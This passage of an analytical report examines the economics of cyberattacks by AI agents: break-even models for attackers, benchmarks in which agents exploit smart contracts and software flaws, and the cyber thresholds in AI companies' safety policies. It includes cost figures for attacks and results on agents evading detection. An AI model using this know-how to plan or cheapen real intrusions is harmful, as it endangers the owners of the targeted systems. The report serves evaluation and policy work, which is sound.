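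- fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output as separate counts, with failed attempts included
- the prices applied, their date and the provider that actually ran the model
- results for cheap models as well as the newest ones, and the amount spent on tasks that no model solved

Separate token counts let other people recalculate the cost when prices change. Rerunning an older model in the current harness would show how much of an improvement came from the harness. Refusals should also be listed separately.

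The evaluator could then publish a forecast before the next test. AISI's tasks cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Six months later, the cheapest model that solves them as reliably should cost $4.74 per task at Zhu's rate, $1.94 if prices fall tenfold a year and 87 cents if they fall fiftyfold. These forecasts differ enough for AISI to distinguish them by repeating the test, provided that it also ran DeepSeek V4-Pro and other cheap models on the same tasks in June. If one of those models already solved every task at 28 cents each, the forecast should have started from that price.

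## What cheaper attacks change for attackers

If breaking into a website costs $5 in tokens instead of $50, an attacker with the same budget can break into ten times as many. Whether attackers would want to depends on what the extra websites are worth to them, and on whether cost was what held them back. The argument that cheap agents will bring many more attacks has four steps:

- An attack pays when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of attacking one more target plus that target's share of the fixed costs.
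- Agents lower the cost of attacking one more target.
- Many targets are worth a little less than an attack on them costs today.
- Attackers will therefore go after many more targets, most of them small.

An attack therefore pays when the gain from a compromised target exceeds the cost per successful intrusion, given in the section on intrusions as F / (N × y) + a / y + m. This break-even value was $138 in the invented budget for the campaign against online shops. A tenfold fall in token prices would lower it to $93, so sites worth between $93 and $138 to the attacker would become worth attacking. At the original token prices, an operator who has already built the harness can ignore its cost of $10 per site and would keep attacking any site worth more than $128.

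### Why most users escape harm

Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why most people come to no harm online despite poor security. In a survey they cite, 90% of people shared passwords across accounts, yet attackers hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. Their answer is that someone who attacks a crowd has to make a profit on average and can't pick out the easy victims in advance. The expected profit from attacking N users is

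(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

where s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft, p is each user's chance of falling for the attack, G is the gain from that user, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all of them.

Their example is a bank account with $100 in it and the owner's dog's name as the password. Suppose 1% of people choose such a password, 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program could find. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers try this, they all reach the same accounts and have to share the money.

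Agents make it cheaper to look up dogs' names, but probably not cheap enough. At one cent a person, a million lookups would cost $10,000 and earn the attacker $100. The price would have to fall another hundredfold for an attacker without rivals to break even.

Florêncio and Herley give five reasons why an attack that works on some people can still lose money, and cheaper agents don't affect all five in the same way. Too few people may fall for the attack, or the average victim may have too little to steal. Lower costs help the attacker in both cases. Another kind of attack may be more profitable. Other attackers may reach the same victims, which becomes more likely when attacks are cheap. If 100 attackers try the same thing, each must expect to share any victim they have more than a 1% chance of compromising. Finally, the bank may block the theft, however little the attacker spends on tokens.

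### Between mass mailings and targeted attacks

Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* divides for-profit attacks into scalable ones, where doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, and non-scalable ones, where the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Phishing emails are scalable. In Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley says that with a scalable attack, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

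Attacks by AI agents are non-scalable because their cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. NorForge's operator spent about $5 per target, so another 1,000 websites would have cost another $5,000. Florêncio and Herley mention a spam campaign that reached 350 million people, which would cost $1.75 billion at $5 each. Agents have made it affordable to give individual attention to thousands of targets, but not to hundreds of millions.

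An attacker who spends money on each target has to choose valuable ones. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley points out that the value of targets tends to follow a power law, in which a few are worth a great deal and most are worth little. For instance, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

A power law also gives a rough estimate of how many targets a fall in price would add. If the number of targets worth more than v is proportional to v^(−α), dividing the break-even value by k multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by k^α. If α is above 1, it also multiplies the attackers' total profit by k^(α−1). The table's first row uses the α that reproduces Herley's wealth figure.

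| α | Victims if break-even falls from $138 to $93 | Profit | Victims if break-even falls tenfold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.5 times | 1.01 times | 10 times | 1.05 times |
| 1.5 | 1.8 times | 1.2 times | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 100 times | 10 times |

The number of victims grows much faster than profits because the new victims are worth little more than they cost to attack. The calculation assumes that every target costs the same to attack, that attackers don't compete and that they know each target's value. Nobody has measured α for what companies are worth to an intruder, so the table shows only how the results depend on α.

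Attackers don't usually know a target's value. Herley illustrates the problem with a population in which one target in 10,000 would yield a profit. An attacker who needs one success in every 20 attacks has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among the rest. If attacks become ten times cheaper, one success in 200 is enough, and the feature needs to be only 50 times as common. For comparison, mammograms flag women who have breast cancer about 14.5 times as often as women who don't. A feature 14.5 times as common among profitable targets would be enough for an attacker who could afford 690 attacks per success.

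### Little-used software and tailored extortion

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that criminals have had to choose between generic attacks on many people and labor-intensive attacks on a few. They expect language models to remove the need to choose, and they tested this for both finding flaws and finding something to sell.

Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than in one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so criminals have mostly ignored small programs. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54, and manual checks confirmed 19, three of them severe. The run cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per severe one.

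They judged that this wasn't yet profitable. Companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of $501 for the same type of flaw. If a flaw's value were proportional to the number of users, one that affects 1,000 people would be worth at most 50 cents, and the cost per severe flaw would have to fall by a factor of 180 to break even.

The second test used the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A cheap model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms. Running the model cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked out from one man's messages that he was having an affair, information an extortionist could use.

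Reading the whole collection with that model would cost several thousand dollars. If one such discovery cost $3,000 and one victim in ten paid, the attacker would have to demand $30,000 from each victim to break even. A tenfold fall in price would lower that to $3,000, which far more people could pay.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that model errors matter little to criminals, because if 10% of attempted exploits fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This argument leaves out the work of finding out which ones failed. In their test, 35 of the 54 reports were false, and people had to check all of them.

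### Two benchmarks that count money

Carlini and colleagues had to guess what a flaw was worth, but this can be measured for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, in a project for Anthropic's fellows program and the training program MATS. An agent gets a simulated copy of the blockchain and an hour to steal what it can.

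Ten models together exploited 207 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. To exclude thefts that the models might have read about in training, Xiao and colleagues then counted only contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took up to $4.6 million from 19 of these, but two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. The other 17 averaged about $22,000. The measured gain doubled every 1.3 months over the year, but this trend must depend heavily on which models exploited those two contracts.

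Measuring the money taken reveals differences that a success rate misses. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited a flaw in a token called FPC. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it drained every pool of money the flaw affected.

These contracts were all known to be vulnerable, so the results say nothing about profit. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues therefore ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 made one attempt at each, at an average of $1.22, and found two new flaws:

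| | Total | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Token cost | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

With only two successes, the profit margin is uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for the cost per flaw is about $480 to $14,000.

Rivals could also remove the profit. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous researcher rescued the money exposed by the other flaw while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging to do so. At these prices, a thief would lose money if others got to more than about 6% of the funds first.

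The simulation also leaves out other costs and risks. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, far more than an ordinary thief could raise, although some blockchain services lend large sums for the length of a single transaction. A real thief would also have to build the agent, hide the proceeds and risk arrest.

Xiao and colleagues' selection criteria give a rare count of targets worth too little to repay the cost of scanning them. Of 23,500 contracts that met their other conditions, about 20,650 had less than $1,000 that a thief could extract by trading. Scanning all of those at $1.22 each would cost about $25,200. At the same success rate, the scan would find 14 or 15 flaws worth at most $14,500 in total, so it would lose money. At a tenth of the price, it would be profitable if the average flaw yielded more than $174. Xiao and colleagues don't report whether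 most of these contracts hold closer to $900 or $9, so it's unclear whether the cheaper scan would make money.

Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens used in a successful exploit fell by 70.2% according to the paper's text, or by 65.8% according to a chart caption. The same budget would therefore buy about three times as many exploits after six months. But these figures cover only successful runs, and nearly all the money in the scan was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing. The cost per flaw will fall as fast only if failed runs also become cheaper.

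BountyBench, the other benchmark that counts money, uses rewards that companies paid for reports of real flaws. Agents try to detect, exploit or fix 40 flaws in 25 systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485. The best agent at detection, OpenAI's Codex with o3, found 12.5% of the flaws in up to three attempts. Those flaws were worth $3,720 in total, so it missed the most valuable one. The same agent fixed 90% of the flaws when told where they were, but exploited only 47.5%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. Software owners set the bounties, and a criminal might make much more or much less from the same flaw.

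### Was the exploit ever the obstacle?

Cheaper exploits lead to more attacks only if cost was holding attackers back. Quantro found that 89% of the vulnerabilities its agents exploited were missing from the US government's list of flaws known to be used by attackers. Exploits for these flaws may have cost too much to write, in which case attackers can now afford many more exploits. Or attackers may have had no use for them, because the flaws gave access to nothing worth stealing or because other exploits already worked well enough.

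Older evidence supports the second explanation for many flaws. Florêncio and Herley recall that when a researcher in 2008 disclosed a serious flaw in the servers that translate internet names into addresses, close to half of those servers were still unpatched. An exploit was available, but no wave of attacks followed, and they saw almost no harm.

Some exploits were expensive, however. Crosley describes a test by Anthropic in which a researcher had GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, turn the public details of a Chrome fix into a working chain of exploits. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. It was a single session, so it doesn't give a success rate. A fall in cost probably matters more for browser exploits than for the thousands of minor flaws on Quantro's list, because few criminals could have afforded browser exploits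 before and Chrome has many users worth attacking.

### From access to money

Herley considers breaking in the easy part of cybercrime. A thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and passes the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices, so the business is limited by the supply of mules rather than passwords. Other kinds of access sell for very little, and Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers, or 10 to 18 cents each. The web servers in NorForge's campaign are surely worth more than a home computer, but they cost about $50 each in tokens alone.

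If attackers must spend their own time making money from each break-in, their income is limited by the number of break-ins or the number of victims they can process, whichever is smaller. An operator who breaks into five sites a day but needs a full day to make money from one will leave four unused. Halving the cost of a break-in saves that operator some money but doesn't produce more paying victims.

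Agents may take over this work too. In a simulated attack, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet transfer $500 from a bank account through the bank's website, which cost about $3. The real bank would have stopped the theft because it asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient. The ARTEX agents that targeted cryptocurrency in 2026 also failed at this stage.

### Buying the same search

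Software owners can run the same agents against their own programs before attackers do. Breunig argues that defenders then have to outspend attackers, and he compares this to "proof of work" in cryptocurrencies, where computers compete by guessing numbers and the side with more computing power wins. The error in his $12,500 price doesn't undermine this argument, because cheaper tokens help both sides and the value of an exploit still determines how much attackers will spend.

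Breunig concludes that companies will add a "hardening" phase to software development, in which agents search for exploits until the budget runs out. He also expects widely used open-source code to benefit, because many companies can share the cost of securing it, though its popularity makes it a more valuable target for attackers.

His rule can be tested on an invented program with 20 flaws, where each run of a model has a 1% chance of finding each flaw. The defender searches first and fixes everything it finds. An attacker then makes 100 runs.

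| Defender's runs | Chance that the attacker finds an unfixed flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 99.5% |
| 300 | 47% |
| 500 | 8% |

Matching the attacker's spending gives almost no protection here, because the defender has to find all 20 flaws and the attacker needs only one. But the defender doesn't have to outspend all attackers combined. If ten attackers made 100 runs each, they would together spend twice as much as a defender with 500 runs, but the chance that any of them found a flaw would be only 12%.

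The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks the analogy is wrong, because enough guesses will always solve a proof-of-work puzzle, while repeated runs of a model on the same code eventually stop finding anything new. From then on, the model's intelligence sets the limit. His example is the old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, which requires combining several harmless-looking mistakes. The weaker models he tried sometimes named the right piece of code without understanding why it was dangerous. He therefore expects better models, and earlier access to them, to decide who wins.

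That was an informal test on one flaw, but other results agree. According to Crosley, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on AISI's range up to step 11, then stalled even though it had tokens left. In the invented program, if the defender's model can never find a flaw that the attacker's model finds in 1% of runs, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding it in 100 runs, however much the defender spends.

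Such an advantage may not last long. Crosley reports that GLM-5.3, whose weights became public in August 2026, produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, announced in April, produced 56.

Flaws can also remain unfixed after they are found, as the backlog from Anthropic's search of open-source software showed, and users still have to install each fix. Little-used software may have no one defending it. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, and only one replied. Xiao and colleagues got no answer from the developers of one vulnerable contract and found no way to contact the developers of the other.

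Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should build their own attacking agents and confine them to monitored test networks. They argue that safeguards in commercial models can't stop criminals who run open-weight ones, and that agents make attacks profitable even at low success rates. The paper is a policy argument and doesn't measure attackers' profits, so its claim about profitability, like other such claims, depends on whether the expected income from an attack exceeds its cost.

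### Who gains most

Which attackers benefit depends on what was limiting them.

| Main limit on attacks | Who gains most from cheaper agents | Who becomes more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of breaking in | criminal groups with modest budgets | small businesses and users of obscure software |
| Turning access into money | spies, and gangs that already have ways to collect payment | organisations with secrets |
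| Ability of the model | whoever gets the strongest model first | owners who are slow to search for flaws or install fixes |

Carlini and colleagues expected criminals to gain more than states, which already have the resources for sophisticated attacks. The opposite may be true if criminals are limited mainly by the difficulty of turning attacks into money, because spies don't need to do that. Vapor Panda's attacks on more than 200 organisations suggest that espionage groups also have more targets than their staff can handle.

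The largest campaigns found in 2026 each reached more than 100 victims, but these counts don't show how many of those victims a human attacker would have reached without agents. Researchers discovered several of the campaigns because the operators left their servers open to the internet, so careful attackers are probably missing from the count. Some of the victims were large companies, including SharkNinja and Deere.

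Much less is known about what these attackers earned. The cryptocurrency thieves made nothing, and only three of the more than 300 certificates stolen from iPhone app services were usable. The 2026 totals for ransomware victims and payments will be a better test once the year is over. If cheaper break-ins are leading attackers to smaller targets, the number of paying victims should rise and the average payment should fall. If attackers are limited by their ability to turn break-ins into money, break-ins should rise while the number of paying victims stays about the same. The average payment could also rise if attackers use better models to reach richer companies.

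## Cost, speed and scale in risk thresholds and test reports

AI companies have to judge how dangerous a model's hacking ability is before they release it, so they can't rely on annual ransomware totals. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy with capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company adds protections or withholds the model. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed judging cyber ability by how much it reduces an attacker's costs. However, none of the three policies gives a figure for the cost, time or number of targets of a cyberattack.

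### Google DeepMind's search for expensive stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger is a sudden fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or impossible for less skilled attackers. It uses a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the intruder's final actions inside the network. It points out that a high score on a hacking task doesn't help a defender work out which stage is about to become cheaper.

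Their method borrows from the way statisticians measure inflation, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. It has four steps:

1. Collect a basket of typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They mention seven types of attack but list six, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages where human attackers struggle most. The costs they consider are time, labour, expert knowledge and the difficulty of repeating the stage against many targets.
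3. Build tests for those stages that measure how much AI reduces each cost.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", which can give more weight to common or serious attacks.

The next table shows why the choice of stage matters. It uses an invented attack that takes a skilled person 80 hours and assumes that AI cuts one stage at a time to a tenth of its length.

| Stage that AI speeds up | Hours before | Hours after | New total for the attack |
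|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 1 | 71 |
| Writing the exploit | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Installing and hiding tools | 10 | 1 | 71 |
| Spreading and reaching the goal | 20 | 2 | 62 |

Speeding up the longest stage nearly halves the time an attack takes, while the same improvement in reconnaissance saves only 11%. This comparison doesn't work for a novice who could never have written the exploit, because there is no baseline.

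Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 new challenges with outside organisations and tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on them, allowing 30 commands per attempt. The model solved 12 challenges, and 209 of its 1,270 attempts succeeded (16%). They report no success on the 12 hard challenges, although their list of solved challenges includes one rated hard, with a success rate of 10%. Results varied widely by skill:

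| Skill | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and hiding traces | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The model was weakest at exploitation, which can take human experts months. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor help much with a high-impact one. They also argued that evaluators had paid too little attention to evasion. However, the 40% partly reflects short tasks, and some tasks let the agent see how the detection worked. On one of these, the agent succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see the detection method and 5% when it couldn't, so the expected number of attempts per success rose from two to 20.

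The paper explains how to measure a fall in cost, but its results section gives success rates and no cost differential score. The limit of 30 commands cut off long attempts. If Rodriguez and colleagues spread their attempts evenly, each challenge got about 25 attempts, and a challenge that the model never solved could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%. An attacker who can retry cheaply might find that rate sufficient.

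The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that AI companies write out specific attack scenarios and identify the bottlenecks where AI could help an attacker most.

### The thresholds in force

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Uplift means help beyond what attackers could get without generative AI. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, referred to cutting the resources needed for an attack by an order of magnitude, but version 3.0 replaced this with the "sufficient uplift" wording that September. Google DeepMind (2025) said version 3.0 "sharpened" its definitions, but the current threshold does not mention cost, so staff must decide how much uplift is sufficient. The newsletter article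 *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of cyber capability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

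The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons risk, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. Anthropic notes that the policy doesn't cover every risk and that separate documents deal with legal definitions, such as those in California's SB 53.

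| Threshold | Operative wording | Cost, time or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift" | no cost or time; scale of harm only |
| OpenAI, High | "bottlenecks to scaling" | scale, without a number |
| OpenAI, Critical | "without human intervention" | "many" systems; no cost or time |
| Anthropic | no cyber threshold | – |

Cost appears elsewhere in OpenAI's policy. To decide which dangers to track, OpenAI considers whether someone could already cause the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the cyber risk partly as lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which could include cost. OpenAI also wrote in October 2026, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity.

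All three companies use cost or time in their thresholds for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's highest level requires AI to replace any of its research teams at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Anthropic allows a factor of five in cost, and one of OpenAI's definitions involves making the same progress in a fifth of the time. The companies know what their own researchers cost and how fast they work, but they don't have this information about criminals. Google DeepMind adds that other people may put far more effort than its own testers into getting dangerous abilities out of a model, but it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than Google into AI research.

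OpenAI's High level comes closest to describing throughput. A direct test would measure how many targets one person can attack with and without the model. Capture-the-flag scores are much weaker evidence. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Expected attempts per success fell from 3.7 to 1.3, so the newer model was cheaper per success only if its average attempt cost less than 2.8 times as much. Axios also notes that the newer models could work on their own for longer, which makes the cost per attempt important.

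### What test reports let a reader calculate

Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to be Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, cited internal tests and expert assessments and said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked this preliminary evidence to stronger monitoring and containment during training. By 1 September the company had run more tests, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time, so the definition of Critical may change.

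In November, OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, a Critical rating. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI credits the model with helping to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Its researchers also used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox. CNA doesn't give the cost, the time taken or the number of attempts. At Quantro's median of $2.83 per exploit, the 948 exploits would have cost about $2,700. At Mythos Preview's $1,730 per flaw in V8, they would have cost $1.6 million. The model helped to produce about 135 exploits a day if the work took a week, or about five a day if it took six months. The count also doesn't show how much the researchers contributed, although the Critical definition depends on the model working without them.

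Other reports supply more of the necessary figures:

| Report | What it gives | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex | Irregular's success rates, from 53% to 86% | 1.2 to 1.9 attempts per success, but no cost |
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 1 success in 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens | about $490 per success, with an assumed token mix |
| AISI on open-weight models | attempts, token limits, dollars and the source of the prices | how much cheaper one model is than another |
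| CNA on GPT-6 Cyber | numbers of flaws and exploits | none of the three measures |

Even in AISI's detailed comparison, it is not entirely clear whether the dollar amounts cover one attempt or five. One more sentence of explanation would let readers calculate the cost of each success.

### What a report should include

A reader can calculate all three measures from a few totals, but not from the success rate alone. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts, five at a time, and two succeed, a success rate of 20%. The attempts cost $800 and take 60 agent-hours in total. The expected cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed, is then $400. Each success takes 30 agent-hours, so with five agents working at once, the evaluator gets one success every six hours on average.

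| What to report | Needed for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and successes for each task, with refusals counted separately | all three measures | a bare percentage doesn't show how uncertain the result is |
| Tokens used in every attempt, by type, with the limit and the prices | cost per success | cached text costs a fraction of new text, and failures use most of the money |
| Start and end times of every attempt, including the ones that failed | time to compromise | the average time of successful attempts is too short |
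| Number of attempts running at once, and whether agents shared findings | throughput | 60 agent-hours can take one hour or two and a half days |
| Minutes of human work | cost per success and throughput | one person can supervise only so many attacks |
| Starting access, final access and any active defence | all three measures | a file on one website and control of a network are different successes |

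Readers can also use the record of tokens for each attempt to draw the capability curve that AISI recommends reporting. Most of this information is already in an evaluator's logs, but someone has to write down human time during the test.

### The case against thresholds in dollars

A company could set its threshold by price, treating a model as dangerous once a successful website break-in costs less than, for example, $10. NorForge's estimate for the campaign against online shops was $50 in tokens. At the rates in the section on projecting prices, that cost would fall below $10 in about three years if prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, eight months at a factor of 10, or five months at a factor of 50. A company would have trouble preparing safeguards for a date that uncertain.

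The cost can also fall below a threshold without a new model. Lu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.86 per solved task in one harness and $9.87 in another. If the threshold were $5, the model would cross it only in the first harness, and an outsider could release a cheaper harness at any time. Cache discounts can have a similar effect. A range attempt that cost AISI about $85 would have cost about $500 if the provider had charged the full input price for every token. Google DeepMind ties new assessments mainly to new models and substantial changes to old ones, so a cheaper harness or a price cut would not automatically trigger one.

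Developers also set the prices of their models. A company that doubled its model's price would double the measured cost of an attack without making the model any less capable. An attacker who stole the model's weights would pay only for computing.

A relative threshold, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, avoids choosing a dollar figure but requires an estimate of the human cost. Estimates of an expert's cost per exploit range from about 3 to 230 times GPT-4's in 2024, so GPT-4 would have fallen short of that threshold on the lowest estimate and far exceeded it on the highest.

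Cost also matters less for some of the disasters that these policies aim to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attacker who could do that much damage in a single attack would hardly care whether it cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cost matters much more if the damage comes from many small attacks. If each break-in did $10,000 of damage, causing $200 billion of damage would take 20 million break-ins. These would cost $1 billion in tokens at $50 each and $100 million at $5 each, assuming the attackers could find that many vulnerable targets.

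The objections apply to defining danger by price, but a fall in price can still be a good reason to test again. A company could keep its thresholds based on what a model can do, publish what each demonstrated capability cost, and repeat the assessment whenever that cost had fallen tenfold, whether because of a new model, a better harness or a cheaper provider.
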